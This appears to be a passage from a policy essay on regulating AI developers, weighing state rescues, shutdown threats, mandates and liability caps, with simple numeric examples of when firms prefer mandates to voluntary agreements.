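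A state backstop faces the Samaritan's dilemma, because people who expect to be rescued have less reason to take care. Buchanan suggested handing the decision whether to help to an agent who must follow instructions. The FDIC's least-cost rule works a little like this, but it has a systemic risk exception, which officials used in March 2023. Banning all exceptions would be dangerous in a panic.

Making a rescue easier to refuse is more promising. If a receiver can keep a developer's model running for hospitals while the shareholders lose everything and the managers leave, officials no longer have to choose between saving the company and cutting off its customers. This requires preparation, such as contracts that survive a takeover and engineers who agree to stay. A developer that had seen those preparations would have less reason to count on a rescue.

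### Threats, rescues and firms that ask for rules

Hammer provisions, emergency orders and compulsory standards work mostly as threats. So does Superfund, although it spends public money, because any surviving polluter may have to pay the whole bill. Last-resort insurance, liability caps and clean-up without cost recovery work mostly as rescues. An antitrust exemption is neither, but a threat may not work without one. If Congress tells developers to agree on a joint delay or face a mandate, they can choose the delay only if the agreement is legal.

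Threats to shut a model down also become less credible as more people depend on it. In June the government showed it was willing to take two of Anthropic's models offline, which should make its next threat more believable. But when it relaxed the order, it restored access first to organisations that ran or defended critical infrastructure. A developer might conclude that selling to such organisations is the best protection against a long shutdown, and having those customers would also make a rescue more likely. If hospitals could switch to another model at short notice, the government would have less reason to shorten a shutdown or rescue the developer.

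The threat of a mandate pushes a company toward a voluntary agreement only if the company would like the mandate less. Suppose a mandate would cost one large developer 2 units, because it already follows similar rules, and each of its rivals 6. If a voluntary agreement would cost the large developer 3, it would prefer the mandate, so it would gain by making the talks fail. This is one reason to be careful with a company that asks for regulation, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have, but it is not a reason to refuse. If the mandate is good for the public, legislators can pass it whatever the company's motives, as long as they check how it would affect smaller competitors.

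Asking for a law also costs a company little while the law is unlikely to pass. If a rule would cost the company 6 and has a 5% chance of passing, supporting it has an expected cost of at most 0.3. The company's support is stronger evidence that it wants the law if it continues once the bill has a detailed text and enough votes to pass.

When a company asks for regulation, officials should check what else it is asking for. Amodei's November proposal consists mostly of threats to developers, since the government could block a training run and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued. Adding a liability cap or a public guarantee to the same rules would weaken that threat, because the company would bear less of its own loss. In the four-firm example, an expected penalty of just over 1 is enough to make a firm delay, but the penalty must be more than 2 if the state has promised to bear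 half the firm's loss.
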